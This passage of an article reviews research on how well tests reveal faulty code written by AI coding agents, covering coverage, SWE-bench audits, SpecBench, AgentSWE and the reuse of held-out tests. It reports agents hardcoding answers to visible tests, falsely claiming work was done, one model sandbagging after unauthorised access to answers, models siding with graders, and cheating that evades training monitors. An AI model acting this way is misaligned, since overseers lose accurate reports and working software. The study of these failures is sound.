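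They also calculated a second score that counted only the mutants in code that the subset ran, which removes the first of the four steps from the comparison. Among subsets of the same size, coverage correlated only weakly with this score. Subsets with high coverage reached more of the mutants, but they were not much better at detecting the ones they reached.

A study by Gopinath and colleagues from the same year seems to contradict this. It compared 250 Java projects, each with its complete test suite, and found that line coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants killed. Gopinath and Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed. Developers often write one test per function or use case, so a suite's size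 and its coverage grow together, and large suites with low coverage hardly exist outside experiments. If that is right, the 2014 experiment understated how much coverage reveals about the suites people actually write. Even so, covering a line does not guarantee that a test checks its result.

The link between coverage and bug detection may be different for test suites written by AI models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had each once contained a real bug. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among suites from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage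 was a poor predictor of detection in every comparison, partly because models often treat the faulty behaviour as the expected answer.

When an agent tests its own new program, nobody yet knows whether the code is right, so high coverage is weak evidence that it is. The number of tests is no better a guide. Zhao and colleagues found that models that wrote more tests didn't reliably catch more bugs. Coverage is still useful for finding code that no test ran, and that no test could therefore have checked. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using it for this and not as a target.

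*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites more direct evidence that checking matters. In a study of Java programs, Zhang and Mesbah found that a test suite's effectiveness rose strongly with its number of assertions, the statements that compare a result with what it should be.

### A Django repair that passed for the wrong reason

An assertion can also check something slightly different from the requirement. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced a case in Django, a widely used Python web framework. Django's command-line tools print through a wrapper, an object that passes text to an underlying output such as the terminal. Outputs often send text in batches, and a program calls *flush* to send any waiting text immediately. Django's wrapper ignored flush calls, so a message such as "Working..." could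 appear late. The task was to make the wrapper pass these calls to the underlying output.

The official test and the agent's repair worked as follows:

1. The test replaces the real output with a mock, an object that records every call it receives.
2. A command writes "Working...", calls flush on the wrapper, and writes "OK".
3. The test asserts that the mock has received a flush call at some point. With the original code it has received none, so the test fails.
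4. An agent running the model Qwen3-Coder added a line to the wrapper's write function, so that every write ended by flushing the underlying output. The wrapper's own flush function still did nothing.
5. The two writes now produced two flush calls. The assertion needed only one, so the test passed, and the agent reported the issue as fixed.

Gao traced each flush call the mock recorded and found that none came from the line that called flush. When he cleared the mock's record after a write and then called flush, nothing reached the underlying output. The patch also made Django raise an error when writing to output objects that have no flush function, which it had previously accepted.

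An agent running another model, Devstral, made a sound repair by giving the wrapper a flush function that passes the call to the underlying output if that output supports flushing. The official test gave the same results for this repair and the bad one.

Coverage would not have helped, because the test ran the line that Qwen3-Coder added. The problem was in the fourth step. The requirement was that calling flush should cause a flush, but the test checked only that one had happened. Ordinary mutation testing might also have missed this weakness, because the obvious mutant of the correct repair deletes the line that passes the call on. This restores the original fault, which the test catches.

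The test could even pass without its command calling flush. Gao removed that call with Django's official repair in place, and the assertion still passed, apparently because Python flushed the output when it disposed of the wrapper at the end. A better test would clear the record of calls just before calling flush and check for a new call before flush returns. This is one patch for one issue, so it doesn't show how often agents' repairs pass this way.

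### Judging old passes again with stronger tests

Researchers can estimate how often wrong work passes by running more tests on solutions that have already passed. EvalPlus, an early example from 2023, expanded the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, about 80-fold. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that EvalPlus generated new inputs with a language model and by altering existing ones, discarded invalid inputs, and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. The larger test suites exposed failures that the original tests had missed.

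SWE-bench is harder to strengthen because its tasks come from real issues in 12 large Python projects. It evaluates an agent's patch mainly with tests that the project's developers wrote to confirm their own fix, and they had no reason to rule out every plausible wrong fix. Two smaller versions are in common use. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that professional developers screened.

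*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers then reviewed any cases where the results differed. One task concerned fitting a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, x and y had gaps in the same places. An agent's patch removed the gaps from x and y separately, which worked in that test but failed with an error when only x had gaps. The team found 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified whose tests were too weak.

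They also found faults in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. It failed to track tests whose output ran over more than one line. Repairing it exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that SWE-bench had recorded as passes for reasons unrelated to weak tests. With both corrections, the totals were 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers' fix had modified. The researchers also ran the project's other tests and generated inputs on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix behaved differently.

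*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits so far. The team strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in stages, which allows a direct comparison between running more code and checking it more closely. A first batch of tests written by a language model exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests aimed at relevant lines that had not yet run did so in 8 more tasks. The team then used mutation testing, planting subtle faults that the existing tests missed and writing tests to catch them. This exposed wrong patches in another 53 tasks, bringing the total to 251.

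The percentages from these audits are easy to confuse because they count different things.

| Audit | Percentage | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 40.9% (Lite), 24.4% (Verified) | Leaderboard entries whose rank changed: 18 of 44 and 11 of 45 |
| *UTBoost* | 28.4% (Lite), 15.7% (Verified) | Wrong patches among those that had passed the weakly tested tasks: 170 of 599 and 92 of 584 |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 7.8% | Passing patches that failed the project's wider tests: 68 of 877 |
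| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | 29.6% | Passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix on a generated test: 260 of 877 |
| *SWE-ABS* | 19.8% | Passing patches from 30 leading agents that failed the stronger tests: 2,184 of 11,041 |

The 40.9 and 24.4 per cent figures measure changes in rank, not rates of wrong answers. An agent's rank can change because its own score changed slightly or because its neighbours' scores fell. At the top of the Verified leaderboard, Amazon's agent dropped from 55.0 to 53.6 per cent and the runner-up from 54.2 to 53.6, so they tied for first place.

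New tests may reject few patches only because they are weak too. *SWE-ABS* ran its own tests and those from *UTBoost* on the same 11,041 patches. The *UTBoost* tests rejected 105, about 1 per cent, while the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected 2,184. Under the *SWE-ABS* tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only lower the number that pass, so a fall in the score doesn't show that the rejected patches were wrong. Of 77 patches that differed from the developers' fix, human reviewers judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. The *SWE-ABS* team inspected its new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the official fix. The team corrected these tests before counting 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections,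 or 15 per cent. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cautions that even the corrected tests derive from the official fix and may require behaviour that the issue did not specify.

One gap in the tests can also account for many rejections, because the same task appears once for every agent that passed it. In one Django task, the code had to convert a database password to text before giving it to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

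These audits estimate the share of passing patches that are wrong, for particular agents on particular tasks. Someone judging a different agent needs the chance that a wrong patch passes, and planted faults give a rough estimate of it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, planted 1,962 small faults in agents' patches for 271 Verified tasks. The official tests missed about 23 per cent of them. If real faults were as easy to catch, a patch with a 50 per cent chance of being correct before testing would have an 81 per cent chance after passing.

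Goel and colleagues also took the developers' own fixes and undid one block of changed code at a time. For a third of the blocks, no official test failed. When the team also compared the program's behaviour with and without each block, the share that seemed unnecessary fell to 3 per cent, so most of the blocks the tests missed did affect the program's behaviour.

The kind of test matters too, because a fault may produce wrong output only when the whole system is running. *GameEngineBench* (2026) gives agents programming tasks in a networked game engine. Its tests range from checks on single functions to end-to-end tests, which run a full game session. Of 493 submissions that passed every other kind of test, 209 failed at least one end-to-end test.

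## Software fitted to the tests the agent can see

An agent that revises its program until the visible tests pass may produce a program that passes those tests but lacks the general behaviour they are meant to check. This is called *overfitting to tests*. Statisticians also say that a curve overfits when it runs through every point in a data set, including random errors, and then predicts new points badly.

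Researchers first studied the problem in automated program repair. Early repair systems made many small edits to a faulty program, ran the test suite on each edited version and reported a version that passed. Qi and colleagues audited three of these systems and found that most of the fixes were wrong and that most simply deleted functionality. For example, if a program crashes while processing a certain kind of file, deleting the code that processes those files stops the crash. The team then built Kali, a repair system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct fixes as the three audited systems. Wu and colleagues point out that in one of the audited setups, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped determine whether it passed its own tests.

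Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used one test suite to guide the repair and an independently written suite to judge the result. Stronger guiding suites led to repairs that did better on the independent suite, at least for the small programs studied. Fixes written by novice programmers also overfitted to the tests.

Wu and colleagues also review work by Long and Rinard, who found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Searching a wider range of edits could therefore reduce the number of correct fixes a system found. If a hundred wrong patches pass for every correct one, a system that tries patches in random order and stops at the first pass will report a wrong patch about 99 times in 100. AI agents choose their edits with far more understanding of the program, but they also often stop once the tests pass.

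### Three things called reward hacking

Researchers now often call overfitting to tests *reward hacking*, a term from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. In practice, people apply it to three different situations.

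One is *deliberate evasion*, where the agent works out how it is scored and pursues the score, knowing that the task is not done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

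In *fitting without intent*, the agent repairs one failing test after another. Each repair looks sensible, but the finished code handles the tested cases and little else.

In cases of *plain inability*, the agent tries to build the general behaviour but manages only the easy cases, which happen to be the ones in the visible tests. It hasn't cheated, any more than a pupil who can add and multiply but can't solve a problem that needs both. This isn't reward hacking under Hu and colleagues' definition, but it looks the same if you compare only the visible score with the score on a harder held-out suite. Running new tests that are no harder than the visible ones can distinguish it from the other two.

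| Situation | Visible tests | New tests of equal difficulty | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate evasion | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Fitting without intent | Pass | Often fail | Often fail |
| Plain inability | Pass | Pass | Often fail |

Test scores cannot show whether an agent evaded the task deliberately or fitted its code to the tests without intent. A person or another AI model has to examine the code or the agent's reasoning to find out. The distinction matters because more varied tests may fix unintended fitting, but an agent that is trying to evade the task may look for a way around those tests too. An agent that lacks the ability to do the task needs a smaller one.

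### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring the problem on large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the team's own solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test combines all three in one query.

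There are 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task on average. The team's measure, which they call the reward hacking gap, is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

A program that passes every visible test and 60 per cent of the held-out tests has a gap of 40 percentage points. The team says the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification. Its own solutions pass both suites, so a full score is possible.

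About 2,000 runs used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100 per cent in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores, although their visible scores were about as good, so a customer comparing models on visible scores alone would hardly have seen a difference.

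The gap also grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But the trend has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation and is a poor guide to the gap on any particular project. The trend also rests on only 30 tasks, however many times agents attempted them. The longest tasks are mostly programs such as compilers, databases and emulators, whose parts depend heavily on one another, and this interdependence may matter more than length.

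More computing time did not solve the problem. An outer program repeatedly called the agent and used one of three strategies to decide which version to develop next. *AIDE* keeps a branching tree of versions and extends the one with the highest visible score. *Linear* keeps revising a single version, and *Autoresearch* does the same but returns to the best version so far. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three. As the search went on, the typical gap stayed above zero, and the largest gaps often grew.

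The team saw a similar pattern in an earlier study of 43 tasks on speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The agent could measure the speed of each program on its own, while the hidden test measured the speed of a full training run that used it. After 10 steps, 26 per cent of tasks showed a gain on the visible test but not on the hidden one, and after 100 steps 58 per cent did. Some of these cases may not be cheating, because a real improvement to a small part can have no measurable effect on the whole. Asking the agent to review its own history for signs of cheating gave inconsistent results. A review after 15 per cent of the steps cut the rate from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but a review after 10 or 20 per cent didn't help. On a separate set of optimisation problems, reviewing every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44 to 65 per cent.

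Zhao and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible suite, leaving the held-out suite unchanged. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task widened by 25 points, and several other tasks barely changed. The database result is less solid than it looks because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests.

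### A database and a compiler

Two of the programs that the team inspected had large gaps between their visible and held-out test scores, for very different reasons. One, a database, passed 100 per cent of its visible tests and 35 per cent of its held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each kind of operation, and each piece worked, but the pieces had no common record of which columns existed or what they were called. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped them by a department column, the grouping code couldn't find the column that the join had added. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. Each visible test checked one feature, and the agent built a program in which each feature worked by itself.

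The other was supposed to be a C compiler, but instead of compiling, it recognised the visible test programs and returned answers the agent had prepared beforehand. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. AIDE's selection rule picked the version with the stored answers as the one the user would get, because it had the higher visible score.

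Such exploits were rare. When the team sorted the finished programs by what had gone wrong, far more had features that failed to work together or mishandled unusual cases.

### Whether the gap measures gaming or difficulty

Despite that finding, Zhao and colleagues write that a positive gap reflects an agent gaming its tests. They reason that the specification already requires everything in the held-out suite, so a program written honestly should pass both suites. But a program written honestly can still have faults, and combined features are harder to get right. Suppose that each feature works 95 per cent of the time, whatever test it appears in. A test of one feature then passes 95 per cent of the time, while a test that needs five features passes only 0.95^5, or 77 per cent, of the time if the failures are independent. This produces a gap of 18 points even though nothing in the program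 was shaped to the tests.

The experiment with extra visible tests helps separate the explanations. On the database task, the agent could make features work together once tests checked for this, so its earlier failure was probably not due to a lack of ability. On the compiler task, the extra tests made matters worse. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code, which suggests that this failure came from the difficulty of the task.

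Zhao and colleagues' test of Claude's C compiler is a useful comparison because the agents that wrote it had never seen SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. It passed over 97 per cent of the tests on valid programs that combined features. Since nobody had fitted the compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, the gap must come from a difference between the visible and held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the GCC torture suite, which guided the compiler's development and, by their account, never tests invalid programs. Shape of Code also found that the compiler accepts code it should refuse.

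Two details complicate the comparison. About half of the held-out tests (150 of 299) came from the same torture suite, so for this compiler they were not really held out. Zhao and colleagues also say that people continuously supervised the project, whereas Carlini says the agents worked largely unattended.

Agents that built a compiler for SpecBench under AIDE had a median gap of 55 points, far above 14.5. Fitting to the visible tests may explain part of the difference, but so may effort, since those runs typically lasted two to four hours and Carlini's project took two weeks. The gap is best read as a measure of how much a visible score overstates a program's quality. That matters to a user who needs a working database, whatever the cause, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheat.

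### AgentSWE and visible cases from the same pool

A fairer test of fitting would draw the visible and held-out cases from the same source, so that neither set is harder. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) did this for one part of a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents. In ten of its 25 tasks, the coding agent builds a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In another ten it adds features to an existing agent, and in the remaining five it tries to raise the score of an agent that already works. The main comparison used five models, all running in Codex.

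The gap between visible and held-out scores was widest for the new agents. The coding agent could test its work on two visible cases, and the finished product was then scored on six held-out cases. Eleven of the 50 runs ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of these agents had its two visible cases written into its code.

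This gap has the same ambiguity as SpecBench's, because the held-out cases deliberately cover parts of the written requirement that the two visible cases leave out. In 58 per cent of the held-out trials that the team traced, the delivered agent failed a basic validity check, nearly always because it stopped with an error or ran out of time. In eight of ten runs in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features, the finished product still violated a requirement named in the feedback when it was run on held-out cases. Neither finding looks much like clever gaming of the tests. The coding agents also made false claims in 6 of 42 final reports on new agents, saying they had completed work that their own records showed they had not.

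Removing the visible cases would prevent the agent from fitting its software to them, but it would also remove the agent's guidance. On the PDF task, Wang and colleagues found that the average score was zero without visible cases and 34 with two. Going from two cases to four did not raise the score on that task, and on a slide-making task the score fell from 34 to 15. The fall may be due to chance, since each setting had three runs and results varied widely between runs, but the benefit of having some visible cases is clearer.

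Only the five improvement tasks draw their visible and held-out cases from one pool. On these tasks, the chosen version scored on average 13.1 points higher than the builder's starting agent on the visible cases, but only 1.8 points higher on the held-out cases. A difference in difficulty between the two sets can't easily explain this gap, because the held-out figure compares the old and new agents on the same cases.

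Luck can explain part of a high visible score, because the benchmark kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests. Suppose an agent produces ten equally good versions, and chance moves each visible score up or down by about 5 points. On average, the best of the ten will look nearly 8 points better than it is, even though no version contains code fitted to the tests. An honest developer who picks the top scorer from a long list will overestimate it in the same way.

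But Wang and colleagues also found code tailored to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 improvement runs. On one benchmark of office-style tasks, two DeepSeek models wrote agents that recognised the visible kinds of task from their wording and followed instructions prepared for each. The agents' visible scores rose by 8 and 59 points, while their held-out scores each fell by 15. Picking a version that scored well by chance would tend to leave the held-out score roughly where it began, so losses of that size suggest that the tailoring did harm. However, only one loss on that benchmark was statistically significant in the team's test.

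### Training that teaches models to please a grader

An agent may also learn during training to fit its code to the tests. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning for coding, and they often reward the agent for passing tests. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman in which such training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

Nobody has to reward a habit directly for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for natural selection. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

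change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose that half of a model's attempts at coding tasks begin by working out what the tests check. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, and the rest earn 0.6. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward, the trait's share would rise by the covariance between trait and reward (0.075) divided by the average reward (0.75). That is a rise of 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. After ten such rounds the share would be 98 per cent. Real training doesn't copy attempts in exact proportion to their reward, but it still makes a trait that goes with high scores more common, whether or not the developers want it.

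Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every training task, whereas a trick for one kind of database helps only with databases. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes models more likely to learn to pursue reward for its own sake. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It aims to replace arguments that are still mostly verbal with quantities that researchers can test.

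Højmark and colleagues looked for the habit in a real model. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary observation can't reveal this, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that wants to help the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs:

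1. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.
2. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse.
3. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured how often each used the style.
4. If the style was more common in the copy that believed the grader liked it, the model was siding with the grader.

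The method gave the right answer on models that the team had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. It also showed that OpenAI's o3 tended increasingly to side with the grader over the course of one training run that included no safety training. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

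The evidence for a general trend is still thin. The main result comes from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after this kind of training and found no such effect, though it was one person's course project. Quotation marks and broken promises also differ considerably from a program fitted to its tests. The link is still plausible, because a coding agent that tries to satisfy its grader will treat a visible test suite as a description of what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found that a second model, gpt-oss-120b, sided with the grader far more strongly after being trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

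A developer can run a monitor during training and lower the reward whenever it detects cheating, but Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. They propose confining whatever the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

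### How held-out tests wear out

Held-out tests are the usual defence against overfitting, but they work only if their results don't influence the program. Suppose a team runs 300 hidden tests on each new version and tells the agent the score. The agent never sees a test, yet the versions that are kept will be those that happen to suit these 300. A manager also passes on information by sending the agent back to work after seeing a poor hidden score. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend withholding both the tests and their results until the final version has been chosen.

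A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how fast the protection fades. Assume that the n held-out tests are a random sample of the ways people will use the program. For one version, written before anyone sees a result, the measured pass rate is within

√( ln(2 / 0.05) ÷ 2n )

of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. With 300 tests, that is 8 percentage points. If the team tests k versions, all written in advance, the 2 in the formula becomes 2k, because any of the k measurements might mislead. For a hundred versions the margin is 12 points. It grows slowly because the formula takes the logarithm of k.

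The calculation changes if the agent learns whether each version was good enough, because it can then write a different next version depending on the answer. There are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and 2^100 possible final versions after a hundred answers. The margin has to cover all of them, since nobody knows beforehand which one the agent will reach. An exact score reveals more than a yes-or-no answer because it can take any of 301 values.

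| How the team uses 300 held-out tests | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| One version, tested once | 8 points |
| 100 versions, all written before any result | 12 points |
| One version, reached after 100 yes-or-no answers | 35 points |
| One version, reached after 100 exact scores | 98 points, so no useful guarantee |

In general, the margin grows with √(ln k ÷ n) when the versions are fixed in advance, but it can grow with √(k ÷ n) when each version depends on earlier results. These are worst cases, but large errors can occur even in a simple example. Someone who knows nothing about a subject fills in 1,000 random answer sheets for a yes-or-no exam with 1,000 questions, and learns the score of each sheet. They then choose each answer on a new sheet by vote, counting sheets that scored above 50 per cent as votes for their answers and the others as votes against. The new sheet scores about 79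 per cent on this exam, though the same person would still score about 50 per cent on any other.

Human competitors rarely come near the worst case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred public data-analysis competitions and found little sign that repeated submissions had caused substantial overfitting. But an agent can submit many more versions than a person, and it may look for information about the tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its interim submissions to learn about a hidden test suite.

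Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, designed a way to use the same held-out data many times. An automatic gatekeeper stands between the developer and the held-out set:

1. The developer asks how well a version performs.
2. The gatekeeper compares its score on the visible data with its score on the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, the gatekeeper reports only the visible score, which the developer already knew.
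4. If they differ by more than a set amount, it reports the held-out score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out data.

The developer learns something about the held-out data mainly when a version has overfitted, and the noise hides the contribution of any single case. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of held-out cases needed grows in proportion to

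ln k × √B ÷ (margin)²,

where k is the number of questions and B is the number of times the two scores may disagree. A developer who rarely overfits can therefore ask an enormous number of questions. The team demonstrated the method on random data that contained no pattern. A classifier tuned in the ordinary way appeared to be right more than 60 per cent of the time on the held-out data, although nothing could truly beat 50. With the gatekeeper, the reported figure stayed close to 50.

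The method doesn't transfer directly to every software project. It assumes that the visible and held-out tests come from the same source, so that the scores differ only through overfitting or chance. SpecBench's held-out tests are harder by design, so the scores would disagree for almost every version and the budget would soon run out. A fuzzer avoids the problem because it keeps generating new tests. If people have to write each test by hand, a team can save the held-out suite and run it once, at the end. If the program fails and the agent has to continue, any tests whose results it has learned are effectively visible, and the team needs new ones to check the next version.

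## Tests written by the agent itself

A project that starts from only a written specification has no tests, visible or held-out, and people rarely have time to write enough of them. So the agent usually writes the tests along with the program.

A test can expose a misread requirement only if its author did not misread it in the same way. Suppose a shop gives 10 per cent off orders of 100 or more. An agent that reads this as "more than 100" will write `>` in the program instead of `>=`. If it then tests an order of exactly 100, the only amount that could reveal the fault, it will record 100 as the right price, when the customer should pay 90. The test will pass, and it will fail if anyone later corrects the program.

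Suppose an agent misreads a requirement in 20 of 100 builds, and a separate tester makes the same mistake in 2 of those 20. The tester's tests fail on the other 18, the agent repairs them, and 2 builds keep the error. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, nearly all 20 keep it, because the agent notices its mistake on a second reading in only a few.

A separate tester also introduces new mistakes. If it too misreads a fifth of requirements, its tests will wrongly fail 16 of the 80 correct builds. Code and tests then disagree in 34 builds out of 100, and in almost half of those only the test is wrong. An agent that always changed the code to satisfy the test would break those correct builds, so someone has to check the specification at each disagreement to see whether the builder or the tester misread it.

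### Weak assertions and missing cases

The calculation assumes that the tests check the requirement at all, and agents' tests often don't. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real open-source projects. The researchers ran each agent's tests on the working code, then again with the code under test replaced by a stub that does nothing. The tests had to pass the first time and fail the second. A language model also judged whether they covered the cases the task called for. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in Codex, met all the conditions 44 per cent of the time.

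Agents often wrote tests that looked thorough but had weak assertions. They tested what a function should do in the expected case, and rarely what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged. One task concerned paperless-ngx, a document manager that can process incoming email according to a user's rules:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which the mailbox held two messages that the user had already read, so the function had nothing to do.
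2. The test called the function and asserted that it returned 0, that a counter of calls stood at 0, and that the mailbox still held two messages.
3. The working function met all three assertions.
4. The graders replaced the whole body of the function with `return 0`. It still returned 0, made no calls and left two messages in the mailbox, so the test passed again.

The reference tests used situations where the function must change something. Marking messages as read raises the counter from 0 to 2, and deleting messages shrinks the mailbox from three to one. The stub fails both tests. GPT-5.4's scenario is still worth testing, because a program that processed old mail a second time would fail it. However, a working function and an empty one both pass it.

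Those agents could read the code they were testing. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents only a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, for each of 165 command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite. They graded the suites by planting an average of 74 faults in each program, each breaking one requirement. Claude Opus 5's suites caught 55.5 per cent of the faults, GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1 per cent, and the other four models' caught less than 40 per cent.

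The agents' tests were mostly right about what they checked, but they left too much out. This was a bigger problem than misreading the specifications. The working program passed 96 per cent of Opus 5's tests, and programs that Opus 5 wrote from the same specifications passed 92 per cent of the reference tests. One program searches code for a pattern and must accept several files at once. A planted fault made it ignore the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search with only one file and missed the fault, while Opus 5 used two and caught it. Another faulty program produced a setup script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5 had checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands, so it missed the fault.

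These faults are deliberately hard to catch. Nearly three-quarters of them make only one reference test fail, out of a typical 679, so the scores don't measure what share of ordinary bugs would escape. But few real projects have such careful specifications. When the team replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, the share of faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5 to 4 per cent.

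### Mocks

Tests can also leave out parts of the real system. A *mock*, like the one in the Django test, replaces a real component, such as a database or web service, and returns replies the test's author has prepared. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and let a developer test a payment without charging anyone's card. But a test that uses a mock shows only that the program works with a component that behaves as the author expects.

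Suppose a payment service reports amounts in pence, but the agent believes it reports pounds. The program treats each reply as pounds, and the agent's mock of the service replies in pounds, so the test passes. A real payment of £12.50 then appears as £1,250. The agent wrote both the program and the mock from the same wrong belief, so the test could not reveal the error.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code changes that developers and agents made in 2,168 projects in 2025. Agents touched test files in 23 per cent of their changes, compared with 13 per cent for everyone else. When agents touched test files, they added mocks 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. Hora and Robbes counted mocks without judging whether each one was needed, so their figures show that agents tend to add mocks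 more often, not how many of the tests are bad. They also quote the programmer Kent Beck, who complained that a model would use a mock "even though the actual object is fine".

### Checks copied from the code

An agent that writes its tests after the program can take the expected answers from the program itself. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. In each of its 291 tasks, the agent receives one written requirement and a program, but is not told whether the program meets the requirement. The agent writes checks, and the researchers run them on a correct program, a program that breaks the requirement, and others that meet it but differ in other ways. The checks are called *faithful* if they reject the program that breaks the requirement and accept the others. When shown a correct program, no agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63 per cent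 of the tasks.

On 100 of the tasks, the team then showed the agents the faulty program instead and told them to treat the written requirement as the standard. Each cell in the table gives the figure for agents that saw the correct program, followed by the figure for agents that saw the faulty one.

| Model | Checks reject the faulty program | Checks reject the correct program | Checks are faithful |
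|---|---|---|---|
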